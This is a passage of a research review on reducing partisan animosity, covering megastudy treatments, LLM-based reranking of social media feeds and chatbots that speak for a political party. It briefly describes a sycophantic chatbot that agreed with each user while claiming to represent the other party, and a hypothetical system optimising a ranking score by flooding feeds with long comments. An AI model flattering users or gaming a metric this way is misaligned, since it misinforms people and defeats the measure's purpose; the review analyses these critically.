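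The booster experiment did not test personalisation, the other half of the developer's reply. The closest evidence comes from *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, which compared generic messages, individually tailored messages and interactive conversations as ways to change people's views on immigration and school education policy. Some groups of participants were easier to persuade than others, but within each group the differences between treatments were generally not significant. Many of these groups had fewer than 100 people per treatment, so the study could have missed a modest advantage for tailored messages. It also measured policy opinions, and personalisation may affect animosity differently. A company that assumes personalisation has a large benefit would still have to test that.

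### Less animosity does not always mean more support for democracy

Voelkel and colleagues also asked participants whether they supported undemocratic practices, such as their own party refusing to accept election defeats. Many researchers had assumed that reducing animosity would also reduce this support. If so, the treatments that reduced animosity most should generally also have reduced support for undemocratic practices most. The team tested this by comparing the 25 treatments with one another.

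Across the 25 treatments, the two effects were weakly correlated, at 0.25 on a scale where 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means no linear relationship. Academics' forecasts implied a correlation of 0.46, and practitioners' forecasts implied 0.50. For support for partisan violence, the forecasts implied 0.46 and 0.51 respectively, but the actual correlation was −0.02.

A correlation estimated from only 25 treatments is imprecise. If we consider them a random sample of possible treatments, the 95% confidence interval around 0.25 runs from about −0.16 to 0.59, which includes the experts' forecasts. Random error in the estimated effects would also tend to weaken the correlation. The result for violence is stronger evidence that the experts were wrong, because its interval (about −0.41 to 0.38) excludes both forecasts.

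Only six treatments reduced support for undemocratic practices, and four increased it. UCLA Anderson Review's *Reducing Partisan Hostility Can Be Surprisingly Simple* reports that these increases ranged from 1.0 to 2.0 points. The largest came from asking people to write about someone they liked in the other party. Three of the four treatments also reduced animosity. The text about Americans' exhaustion with conflict lowered animosity by 10.2 points, the second-best result in the megastudy, but raised support for undemocratic practices by 1.0 point.

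A different kind of treatment worked best against undemocratic attitudes. Telling participants that the other party's supporters mostly reject undemocratic actions lowered participants' own support for such actions by 5.8 points. A video about the collapse of democracy in other countries, which ended with the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, lowered it by 4.7 points. But the video also increased support for partisan violence by 2.3 points, mainly among the most conservative Republicans.

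One result supports the experts' assumption. Treatments that reduced animosity also tended to make people less willing to vote for undemocratic candidates from their own party, with a correlation of 0.56. Voelkel and colleagues suggest that animosity matters more for this outcome because refusing to vote for such a candidate could help the other party win. But among the treatments that worked mainly by reducing animosity, only the four that reduced it most also significantly reduced support for these candidates. The text about exhaustion was one of the four, so whether it helped or harmed democracy depends on which question the researchers asked.

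### Two predictions for AI counter-messaging

If a company tests an AI system that replies to hostile political comments, and readers rate the other party 6 points higher immediately afterwards, that increase will overstate the lasting effect. At the meta-analysis's rate of decay, about 1.5 points would remain after a week and 0.4 after two. Using the megastudy's more favourable figure, about 1.9 points would remain after two weeks. AI authorship is no reason to expect slower decay. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), a five-minute chat raised warmth by 9.75 points, but most of the gain had gone a week later.

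The company also can't reduce every immediate score by the same proportion, because some treatments last longer than others. In *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity* (2025), people argued for the side they opposed, either in writing or in a debate. Both exercises reduced animosity at first, but only the debate still had a detectable effect at a follow-up typically one to four weeks later. A company that chose between two such exercises by their immediate scores could easily pick the one whose effect fades sooner.

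The second prediction is that a fall in animosity will not by itself show that the system has been good for democracy. The company would need to measure support for undemocratic practices, undemocratic candidates and violence separately, and measure it again later. Voelkel and colleagues followed up ten effects on support for undemocratic practices and partisan violence after two weeks, and only one had lasted.

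## Reordering the feed: from the Meta election studies to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge

People see their feeds every day, so a change to the order of posts can keep affecting them for as long as the platform keeps it, unlike a video or a survey exercise. Researchers have tested about ten such changes on real accounts in the United States. The earlier ones used rules that ignored what the posts said, such as putting the newest first, and none had a detectable effect on affective polarization. In two later experiments, language models sorted posts by their content, and thermometer ratings changed by one to two points.

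### Changing the feed without reading the posts

During the 2020 presidential election, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, let academics run experiments on both platforms. Meta's researchers took part, but the lead academics controlled the analysis and the text of the papers, took no money from the company and could publish without its approval. Three of the experiments ran from 24 September to 23 December.

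In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one for a random set of Facebook and Instagram users. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil content on Facebook. In a companion experiment, *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News* (2023), the same group removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. Those users saw much less political news, clicked and reacted less, and knew less about the news. Neither change had a detectable effect on affective polarization, although the experiments could have detected one of about 0.03 standard deviations.

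The third experiment, run among 23,377 users, demoted all content from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's politics. According to *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, such sources supplied 53.7% of what the control group saw and 36.2% of what the treated group saw, or about 143 posts a day against 92. More of the freed space went to sources with no clear leaning (up from 25.6% to 35.9%) than to opposing ones (up from 20.7% to 27.9%). Treated users liked and shared the like-minded posts in their feeds at a higher rate than the control group did. None of the eight main attitude measures changed, and none of 272 estimates for particular groups of users showed an effect.

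The experiment changed the feed a lot but only slightly reduced the amount of hostile politics in it. For the median US user, only about 7% of Facebook content was political. Uncivil posts made up about 3% of what the control group saw, and the treated group saw roughly one fewer a day. If hostile posts are what makes people dislike the other party, the experiment barely reduced their exposure to the cause.

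In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran a similar test on X, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). They randomly assigned users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. The sample was 4,965 active US users, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*. Some had already been using the algorithmic feed and others had not, so the researchers could study both switching it on and switching it off in the same experiment.

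People who switched on X's feed algorithm engaged more and moved to the right on current issues. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, according to the passage quoted in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. Switching the algorithm off did not reverse this, which Gauthier and colleagues say is partly because it had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts afterwards. Party identification did not change, and Stray and colleagues note that affective polarization did not either.

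The result on X is one reason to be careful with Meta's null results. Facebook's users had used its algorithmic feed for years before the experiments. If the algorithm had already shaped whom they followed and what they thought, switching them to a chronological feed in the autumn of 2020 came too late to show that. The Meta studies are therefore poor evidence of how the old feed had affected people, though a company planning a new ranking rule can still rely on them to learn what happens when a platform changes an established feed for a few months.

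The choice of posts also seemed to have some immediate effect. Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, asked users how they felt about each political camp after every tweet they read. Tweets selected by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm left them with a worse view of the other side than tweets from a chronological timeline did. It was unclear whether such reactions add up to a lasting change in attitude, but they were a reason to look at the posts themselves.

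### Picking out hostile posts with a language model

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues targeted the posts most likely to polarize because they thought earlier treatments had been too diffuse. An opposing source can post a polite argument or an insult, and a chronological feed may contain plenty of both. *Science* published a later version of the work in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

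They looked for eight things in a post: dislike of opposing partisans, support for undemocratic practices, support for partisan violence, support for undemocratic candidates, opposition to working with the other party, distrust of people in general, avoidance of the other party's members, and a biased reading of politically charged facts. Voelkel and colleagues had measured the same eight as people's attitudes in their megastudy of short treatments.

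The participants were 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans who used X and whose feeds were at least 5% political. They installed a browser extension in the summer of 2024 and agreed to use X on a computer every day for ten days. The first three days served as a baseline, with no change to the feed. On the remaining seven, the system worked as follows:

1. The participant opened X's algorithmic "For You" feed. The extension intercepted the batch of about 35 posts coming from X's server and sent it to the researchers' server before the browser displayed anything.
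2. The server extracted the text of each post, including any quoted post and the title and description of any linked article.
3. A small, fast classifier separated political posts from the rest. The researchers had trained it on 45,000 posts that GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, had labelled.
4. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheaper and quicker OpenAI model, received the political posts in groups of up to ten. It got eight prompts for each group, one per category, and answered yes or no for every post.
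5. The server counted the yeses. A post with four or more counted as hostile or antidemocratic.
6. The server then rearranged the feed. In one experiment it moved these posts down, further if they had more yeses. In the other it inserted an extra one at a random position about every 30 posts. The extra posts came from the 100 highest-scoring ones that X had recommended to other participants with the same politics in the past day.
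7. The browser displayed the result. All this added about three seconds when the feed first loaded, including for the control groups, whose posts stayed in their original order.

Some of the definitions are broad. The prompt about biased facts also covers messages that "discuss a controversial issue with a certain political stance", which describes much ordinary commentary. Requiring four yeses helps screen out such commentary, but the treatment still covered more than threats and abuse. During the baseline, about a third of the political posts that people viewed met the threshold. These posts made up roughly a tenth of everything they viewed.

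The table compares treated participants with the control group from their own experiment, on scales from 0 to 100. All eight differences are statistically significant.

| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts (727 people) | More hostile posts (529 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth toward the out-party, after the experiment | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth toward the out-party, asked in the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
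| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

Feelings of calm and excitement did not change. In the final survey, people reported how often they had felt each emotion while reading social media over the past week. Their answers no longer differed detectably between groups, so the effects on anger and sadness were probably brief. The effect on warmth did appear in that survey, and Piccardi and colleagues found no sign that it differed between Democrats and Republicans.

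Warmth moved in opposite directions in the two experiments, as one would expect if the posts were the cause, and together the results are stronger evidence than either would be alone. About three quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect of the extension on their experience, so it is unlikely that many were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

The size of the effect is much less certain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points for the experiment with fewer hostile posts, and from −4.79 to −0.17 for the one with more. Treated participants saw 91% fewer hostile posts in the first experiment and 23% more in the second. About a tenth of the roughly 158 posts people viewed each day were hostile, so the changes amount to roughly 15 fewer posts a day or four more. Adding four posts seems to have had as large an effect as removing 15. This may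 be because the added posts were among the most hostile available, or the true effects may be less alike than the estimates. Either way, halving the hostile posts would not necessarily give half the effect.

The 2024 paper reports no significant change in visits, time spent, likes or reposts. People shown fewer hostile posts spent 42.2 minutes a day on X, compared with 46.8 in the control group. Chance could easily produce that difference in a study of this size, but a company would care about a real 10% loss. In the baseline data, political posts got more likes and reposts than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than other political posts. An algorithm that ranks by engagement may therefore promote hostility mainly because it promotes politics.

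The experiment's final survey measured warmth toward the other party but not toward people's own, so nobody can calculate how the thermometer gap changed. The survey took place the day after the treatment ended, so whether the effect lasted is unknown. None of the seven other attitudes measured, including support for partisan violence and for undemocratic practices, changed significantly after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

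### Five ways to promote better posts

Bridging-based ranking is one way to choose what should replace hostile posts that a feed has pushed down. It favours content valued by people who usually disagree with each other. Community Notes, the system that lets X's users add context to misleading posts, applies this principle by requiring a note to have support from people who have tended to disagree. Bridging-based ranking would place a post with moderate approval from both camps above one that delights one camp and enrages the other, which ordinary engagement ranking can promote.

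To rank this way, a platform needs to know who approved of what. Outside researchers usually don't know this and have to guess from the text. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the contest behind Stray and colleagues' experiment, tested two ways of guessing, along with some quite different ideas. According to the challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions*, teams submitted ranking algorithms for $60,000 in prizes, and academic judges assessed them. The experiment tested three of the entries and two rankers that the organisers built on Google Jigsaw's Perspective API. Jigsaw paid part of the cost of testing those two.

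Uprank Bridging, one of the organisers' rankers, sorted posts and comments by the average of six scores from Perspective: reasoning, personal story, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. The other, Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, also subtracted points for undesirable qualities:

score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

Here "bridging" is the same six-part average. "Persuasion" covers fearmongering, stereotyping and a blend of scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation, and "toxicity" covers insults, threats, attacks on people's identity and general toxicity. Suppose a moving personal story that blames the other party scores 0.6 for bridging, 0.4 for persuasion and 0.2 for toxicity, while a bland but friendly post scores 0.4, 0 and 0. Uprank Bridging puts the story first, but the second ranker reverses the order because it gives the story 0.3 and the bland post 0.4. It would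 also rank an angry story of real injustice below the bland post, which is the kind of outcome Kreiss and McGregor worry about. Both rankers moved a typical post by about 30% of the list's length, or 15 places in a list of 50, without adding or removing anything.

The three contest entries all brought in posts from outside the user's feed:

- Diverse Approval replaced political posts with ones that GPT-4o-mini guessed would score at least 3 out of 5 for value and interest with both an average Republican and an average Democrat. The team did not systematically check these guesses against the opinions of real Republicans and Democrats.
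- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that GPT-4o, a larger model, had marked as ideologically surprising, such as a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration. It also used people's survey answers to find posts they would disagree with from sources they mostly agreed with, and the reverse.
- Add News removed nothing. It inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets, a quarter of them from left-leaning sources, a quarter from right-leaning ones and half from the middle, and matched them to topics the user had recently seen. The stories made up at most 15% of a person's daily posts.

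### What changed and what did not

The experiment covered Facebook, X and Reddit and ran from September 2024 to February 2025. Of its 9,386 participants, a little over a quarter were in the control group, and each ranker had about 1,300 to 1,450. The table gives the change relative to the control group. The polarization and user experience indexes are in standard deviations, and time is in minutes per day. Bold estimates are significant at the 5% level.

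| Ranker | Polarization | User experience | Time on Facebook | Time on X | Time on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **+0.48** | **−0.22** |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | **−0.51** | +0.01 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | **+0.36** | −0.14 |
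| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five together | **−0.027** | **−0.038** | **−0.37** | **+0.32** | **−0.20** |

All five rankers lowered the polarization index, though only two did so significantly on their own. The table is not a reliable guide to which rankers work better, because Stray and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between them. The estimates suggest that subtracting toxicity improves on promoting bridging posts alone, but that difference was not significant either.

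The pooled effect on the broader polarization index, 0.027 standard deviations, is significant at the 5% level, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.003 to 0.05. The paper's abstract also reports a 1.5-point reduction in the thermometer gap, but that result is significant only at the 10% level, and its interval runs from a 3-point reduction to a tiny increase.

Participants warmed to the other party by 0.025 standard deviations and cooled toward their own by 0.028, and neither shift was statistically significant alone. If the 1.5-point improvement divides in the same way, only about 0.7 of a point is added warmth toward the other party. Someone who thinks the problem is contempt for opponents would count only that part, about half of the improvement, while someone who thinks it is blind loyalty may welcome all of it.

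In *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's organisers compare their 1.5-point effect with Piccardi and colleagues' 2.1 and the 0.96 from Levy's Facebook subscriptions, and see the beginnings of a replicable line of research. All three results point the same way, but the 2.1 is for warmth toward the out-party alone, and the challenge's nearest equivalent is 0.7. A smaller effect in the challenge would not be surprising, since Piccardi and colleagues chose people with political feeds and asked them to use X only on the web.

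The pooled rankers had no detectable effect on most of the other outcomes: well-being, empathy for the other side, support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, and knowledge of the news. Even Add News, a ranker meant to inform people, did not improve their scores on news questions. General trust in people did rise slightly, by 0.062 standard deviations.

The rankers also made social media a little less pleasant. The experience index covers meaningful connections, learning something useful, and seeing things that affected the user badly or seemed bad for the world. It fell most with Add News, one of the two rankers that clearly reduced polarization. Stray and colleagues suggest that news may simply be depressing, and that the inserted posts may have pushed out content from accounts people had chosen to follow. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced polarization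 nearly as much with no detectable loss in experience, so on this evidence it looks like the better choice for a platform.

### Did people really spend more time on X?

The increase in time spent on X is the experiment's most commercially interesting result, and the organisers use it to argue that a platform can reduce polarization without losing users. Time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, around 11% of the average of about three minutes. It fell by about 7% on Facebook and about 11% on Reddit.

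The pooled time figures need a caution, however. They match the separate estimates for the organisers' two Perspective rankers to within 0.001 minutes on all three platforms, as if the contest entries had contributed nothing. The probable reason is the statistical model, which compares people on the same date and at the same stage of treatment. The Perspective rankers started in early September and the others a month later, so most users of the later rankers had no one in the control group to match. A simple average of the five separate estimates for X is 0.13 minutes, less than half the published figure, because Diverse Approval reduced time there by half a minute. (The polarization estimate comes from a different model, and it does agree with the average of the five.)

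*Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev 2024), the study's registered plan, defined the main measure of active time as the sum across the three platforms. That sum fell by 0.19 minutes (about 11 seconds) a day, which was significant only at the 10% level. For the business case, the fairest summary is a loss of perhaps 2% overall, with large, unexplained differences between platforms.

### How far to trust the pooled effect

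More than 250,000 people began the screening survey, 17,095 installed the extension, and 9,386 both kept it for a week and completed the first survey. Only 53% of those answered either of the two later surveys. Treated and control participants answered at almost the same rate, and the rate did not differ significantly for any single ranker, so there is no sign that a ranker ruined the comparison by driving away its most irritated users. The comparison between groups is therefore probably sound, but it applies to people who were unusually willing to keep the extension and answer surveys.

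Before seeing the results, the researchers had registered a plan to pool the rankers. Pooling was also nearly necessary, because they had expected about 1,500 people per ranker to be enough to detect effects of 0.1 standard deviations, and the effects turned out to be less than half that. The pooled result supports the general claim that informed researchers can design feeds that reduce polarization slightly. But a platform can't install all five rankers together and would have to pick one. If it picked the ranker with the largest estimated effect, it should expect a smaller effect, closer to the average of the five, because the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high.

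The experiment also had ten primary outcomes. The pooled polarization result, with a p-value of roughly 0.02, would not remain significant after a strict correction for ten tests, although the finding of worse user experience would. I would not dismiss the polarization result for that reason, since Piccardi and colleagues had already found a similar effect, but it is weak evidence on its own.

The experiment lasted six months, but the last survey took place in January, three to four months after the rankers started. More people (5,700, against 3,739) answered the earlier survey, held in the week before the November election, when the three contest entries had been running on Facebook for only one to two weeks. The published estimate combines both surveys. It shows that the effect did not depend on a single sitting, unlike the effects of the megastudy's short treatments, but it does not measure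 the effect of six months of reranking.

The experiment could not reorder feeds on participants' phones. Participants had to do at least 30% of their social media browsing on a computer, so for some of them most of what they read stayed the same. This probably made the effect smaller than it would have been if the experiment had covered every device. Nobody can say how much smaller, because dose and effect were only loosely related in Piccardi and colleagues' experiments.

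The Meta studies are more consistent with the Challenge's results than their headlines suggest. The smallest effect that Meta's experiments could detect was about 0.027 standard deviations, so a chronological feed might have changed affective polarization by half as much as the Challenge's rankers did and gone undetected. The Challenge's organisers think that Meta's experiments found no effect because they tested different algorithms, which may also be true. Together, the studies show that sorting by content has a small effect and that cruder changes have a small effect or none.

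### Would a whole platform see a larger effect?

Stray and colleagues give two reasons, besides the absence of phones from the experiment, to expect a larger effect across a whole platform. They argue that less polarized users like and share less polarizing material, so reducing one user's polarization would also improve other people's feeds. They also expect that politicians, journalists and others who depend on attention would start to write whatever the new ranking rewards.

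Related experiments give the argument about sharing some support. The argument about writers may be more important but is harder to judge. Milli and colleagues point out that experiments on individual users miss any effect a ranking algorithm has on what people produce. Writers who want to be seen might become more constructive, but they might also learn to add a personal story and some respectful phrases to the same attack. That would raise the score under the Perspective rankers without making readers like anyone better. There is a fair case that a platform-wide effect would be larger, but no one has measured it, so a company should not scale up the 1.5-point estimate.

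The experiment does not establish the organisers' further claim that the effects of an algorithmic change are permanent and potentially compounding. An effect may last as long as the ranker runs, but nobody surveyed participants after it stopped, and the paper gives no separate estimates that would show whether the effect grew between November and January. Some of the team are now building similar feeds for Bluesky, a smaller social network, which would finally put the rankers on phones and in long-term use. But users will choose these feeds themselves, so the results will come only from volunteers.

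### A model that sorts but does not learn

Both experiments needed language models because no human team could have read every post in thousands of feeds within a second or two. The models only labelled or scored posts, and neither experiment used participants' thermometer ratings, anger or time on site to adjust the models' later behaviour.

These are therefore tests of AI rankers as largely fixed treatments, although the Diverse Approval team changed its settings by hand several times, for example to stop showing posts from before the election once the result was known. Two of the contest entries tailored posts to each user, but the rules for doing so did not change. Apart from the posts that Add News and other contest entries inserted, the rankers worked with material that the platforms' own algorithms had already selected for engagement. The results therefore measure the effects of applying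 largely fixed rules to Facebook, X and Reddit as they were in 2024.

Because the models only sorted posts, the findings should still hold fairly well if the model changes. A newer model would label some posts differently, but if it follows the same definitions, users will see much the same feed. The findings would no longer carry over if a company kept the scores but started training a system to raise them. The Challenge offers a small example of the risk. Its organisers had planned to reward posts for nuance, but dropped that score when they found that it mostly detected long comments. In their ranker, the mistake would have moved some long comments up the page, but a system that wrote or selected posts to maximise the score could have filled the page with them.

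## Chatbots that speak for the other party

Language models can converse with people as well as sort their feeds, and researchers have built chatbots that speak as a typical Republican or Democrat. They hope to give people the benefits of contact with the other party without having to find a willing opponent. Right after the chat, people feel warmer toward the other party, by about as much as after a good conversation with a human opponent, but most of this effect is gone a week later. It is less clear what people learn about a party from a chatbot that does not belong to it.

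### Strangers on a video call

The best human comparison comes from *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*. In 2021, Santoro and Broockman paired Democrats with Republicans for video calls. In their first experiment, 478 people talked for about 12 minutes about what a perfect day would look like. Everyone's partner supported the other party, but the researchers told only the treated group. The experiment therefore measured the effect of knowing the partner's party, separately from the effect of the conversation itself.

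People who knew rated the other party's voters 9 points warmer. They were also more likely to think those voters respected people like them. Ratings of their own party's voters did not change, so the thermometer gap must have shrunk by about the same amount. Neither effect remained three months later. Nine measures related to democracy, such as willingness to vote for a candidate who violates democratic norms, did not improve even at first.

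The second experiment, with 338 people, added two political topics. Some pairs discussed what they liked about their own party, and others what they disliked about the other one. Discussing a perfect day increased warmth again, but neither political topic had a significant effect on it. People who had to explain what they liked about their own party felt less listened to. The pairs who discussed the parties' flaws talked longest, were more convinced afterward that such conversations are important, and often agreed with criticisms of their own side.

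Other conversations between people have had longer-lasting effects. CIVICA's *Bridging the divide* reports an experiment in which a single conversation with an opponent reduced affective polarization for at least three months. The Fulcrum's *Reducing hostility with cross-party conversations* describes meetings involving more than 500 people around Philadelphia that lowered partisan hostility by almost 20%, although participants first read an article about how much the parties have in common.

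Getting people into such conversations is hard. In Santoro and Broockman's first experiment, 7,756 people completed a screening survey and 478 ended up in a conversation. Eligibility checks, scheduling and software explain part of the loss, but a programme meant to reach millions would face the same obstacles.

### Replacing the opponent with a bot

*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* reports five experiments with 3,960 American partisans. Lira Luttges and colleagues use the term "synthetic contact" for a conversation with a chatbot that represents the other party.

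The researchers first measured how much people want to avoid such a conversation. The 608 participants repeatedly chose between talking to an opponent about immigration for three minutes and writing about their own death. The researchers adjusted the writing time until each participant was indifferent between the two, and participants had to carry out their last choice. On average, participants found talking to a human opponent as unattractive as writing about death for 9.65 minutes, and talking to a bot as unattractive as writing for 5.06 minutes.

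The medians were much closer, at 3.38 and 3.00 minutes. The typical participant barely preferred the bot, and most of the difference in averages comes from a minority who would put up with a lot to avoid a human opponent. Bots may be most useful for that minority, since they are the least likely to join a conversation with a human.

The team then tested whether the chats change feelings. Among 500 people from both parties, a ten-minute chat about environmental policy raised warmth toward the other party by 4.3 points and lowered warmth toward people's own party by about one point. This study had no control group. In an experiment with 679 Democrats, one control group spent ten minutes arguing with a bot about whether cats or dogs are better, and another played the video game *Space Invaders*. Their average ratings of Republicans afterwards were 17.0 and 17.1, compared with 29.2 among Democrats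 who had talked to a Republican bot, so neither chatting with an AI in itself nor a ten-minute distraction can explain the effect.

The control groups do not rule out the possibility that participants gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Someone who rates Republicans after ten minutes with a friendly Republican bot can guess what the researchers hope to see much more easily than someone who has been arguing about cats.

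A choice with real consequences is harder to explain in this way. In another experiment, 1,069 people from both parties spent five minutes with either an out-party bot or the cats-and-dogs bot. They then had to choose between a three-minute conversation with a real person from the other party and three minutes of writing about death. Of those who had talked to the out-party bot, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of the others. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is wide, from about one percentage point to about twelve. Still, this may be the most useful result of the five experiments, because it suggests that a bot can encourage conversations with real opponents as well as replace them.

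In the last experiment, conducted among Democrats, a five-minute chat with a Republican bot raised ratings of Republicans by 9.75 points, but most of that gain had disappeared a week later. By then, the chat group rated Republicans only 1.03 points higher than the control group did, with an interval from −0.41 to 2.47. Because many Democrats rated Republicans at or near zero, the average was a poor summary, so the researchers also analysed how people ranked relative to one another. By that method, about a fifth of the effect remained, and it was statistically significant. The remaining effect seemed to be concentrated among the most extreme partisans, but the planned test of that difference was not significant.

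### What people learned from the bots

Lira Luttges and colleagues also checked whether the chats made people's beliefs about the other party more accurate. In the 500-person study, participants answered six questions about environmentally friendly consumption on a scale from 1 to 5, where higher numbers mean greener attitudes. They then guessed how a typical member of the other party would answer. The researchers also asked the bots the same questions.

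| | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Party members' own answers | 3.73 | 4.15 |
| The other party's guess before the chat | 2.16 | 3.96 |
| Answers of the bot representing the party | 3.08 | 4.58 |

Both bots were more extreme than the people they represented. Democrats had been so wrong about Republicans that the Republican bot still brought them closer to the truth. Republicans' average guess about Democrats was off by only 0.19 points, while the Democratic bot was off by 0.43. Republicans' beliefs still improved, probably because individual Republicans had made larger errors in both directions that partly cancelled out in the average. The typical error of an individual Republican fell from about 0.70 points before the chat to about 0.54 afterwards.

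A chatbot that exaggerates the other party's views can still correct people who exaggerate them more. On a topic where most people already know roughly where the other party stands, the same bot could make them less accurate. A company would need to compare its bot's answers with survey data on each topic before claiming that the bot corrects misperceptions.

The researchers think the chats create warmth mainly by giving people information that contradicts their stereotypes. Democrats whose beliefs improved most tended to warm most. Among Republicans, the two changes were unrelated, yet they still warmed by about 3.5 points. The team also had a language model rate all the conversations for how much the bot contradicted stereotypes, and the party bots scored much higher than the cats-and-dogs bot (2.83 against 1.33 on a five-point scale). That comparison is weak evidence because the scoring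 rules gave the lowest score to any bot that represented no group.

The bots' manners may also have contributed. In the earlier studies, the researchers gave the bot a few lines of instructions to answer as an American consumer who belongs to the party. For the costly choice and the one-week follow-up, they added instructions to acknowledge what is reasonable in the opposing view, admit where one's own side gets things wrong, bring up shared values and be warm. Few people of either party talk like this for five minutes, so the bots in those two experiments were more gracious than most partisans would be.

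Lira Luttges and colleagues point out that talking about politics with their bots made people feel warmer toward the other side, which did not happen in Santoro and Broockman's video calls. They suggest that people take in disagreement more easily when nobody is there to judge them. This is plausible, but the tasks also differed. The human pairs had to praise their own party or criticise the other one. The people talking to bots had to find out what the other side thinks about the environment or immigration, which is closer to an interview than to an argument. A proper test would use the same task with human and artificial partners.

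### When the bot breaks with its party

In most political conversations, people can guess what an opponent will say. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) tested whether conversations reduce polarization more when that guess is wrong. A chatbot makes this test possible because researchers can set its party and opinion separately.

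In a September 2025 study, 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each picked a political issue and wrote down their view of it. A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then replied as a member of their own party or the other, and either agreed or disagreed with them. The conversation ran for up to four exchanges. The table compares three of these four bots with the fourth, which spoke as a member of the participant's own party and agreed with them. The first three columns are in thermometer points, and satisfaction is on a five-point scale.

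| Bot | Thermometer gap | Warmth toward own party | Warmth toward out-party | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagrees | −3.12 | −2.28 | about +0.8 | −0.80 |
| Out-party, agrees | −5.29 | −1.03 | +4.27 | −0.28 |
| Out-party, disagrees | −3.02 | about −0.7 | +2.28 | −0.71 |

(The two approximate figures are what remains of the change in the gap once the other component is subtracted.)

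The gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other party shrank in all three cases, but only the opponent who agreed with them made them much warmer toward the other party. The dissenter from their own party narrowed the gap mostly by making them cooler toward their own side, which can't be seen from the gap alone.

Kim and colleagues had not expected the disagreeing out-party bot to have much effect, and they interpret its effect cautiously. When they looked only at people who had correctly noticed whether their bot agreed or disagreed, the effect was smaller and no longer significant. However, 97% of people recognised agreement from their own party's bot, while only 63% recognised disagreement from the out-party bot, perhaps because the researchers had told all the bots to stay civil. Excluding everyone who misread their bot therefore removes far more people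 from some groups than from others, so the groups are no longer strictly comparable.

Another limitation is that the baseline chat may itself widen the gap. Kim and colleagues used an agreeing bot from people's own party as the baseline because most political talk is of that kind. If such a chat does widen the gap, part of the improvement in the table comes only from avoiding that harm. The figures are therefore more useful to a company whose chatbot already agrees with its users than to one adding a chatbot for the first time.

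At least a month later, 82% of the participants answered a second survey. The gap was still between 0.6 and 1.7 points smaller in the three groups than in the comparison group, but none of the differences was significant. The clearest lasting change was that people who had met a dissenter from their own party still saw their party as further from their own position, by about 4 points on a 100-point scale. The chats had no detectable effect on support for partisan violence or undemocratic practices at any point, although most people's support was already so low that it could hardly fall.

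Users found all three bots in the table less satisfying to talk to than the one that shared their party and opinion. They also trusted AI less after these chats, especially those in which the bot broke with its party. If users could choose, many would presumably pick the bot that did least to reduce the gap. The question about willingness to have similar discussions in future concerned the group that the bot represented, so the falls of 0.63 and 0.82 points for the two out-party bots largely reflect people's preference for discussing politics with their own party. They don't contradict the finding that a chat with an out-party bot makes people somewhat more willing to meet a real opponent.

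The most effective bot also raises an honesty problem because it was sycophantic, agreeing with whatever the participant had written while speaking for the other party. After talking to it, people placed the other party 11 points closer to their own position. This would have corrected exaggerated beliefs on some issues and created false ones on others, but the experiment did not compare people's estimates with what party members think. Participants rated bots that broke with the party they spoke for as less accurate representatives of it. A product that told Democrats that Republicans agree with them about abortion, and told Republicans that Democrats agree with them, might narrow the thermometer gap by misinforming both. Kim and colleagues present their bots as a way to isolate a psychological mechanism, not as something to deploy, and the design suits that purpose much better.

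### Bots without a party

A bot can also argue with people without claiming to belong to any party. Hruschka and Appel had 1,035 Americans chat with a bot about whichever of four issues, including gun regulation and aid to Ukraine, they held the most extreme view on. One version argued bluntly, while another acknowledged the person's view and asked questions as it made its counterarguments. A control group talked to a bot about firefighters.

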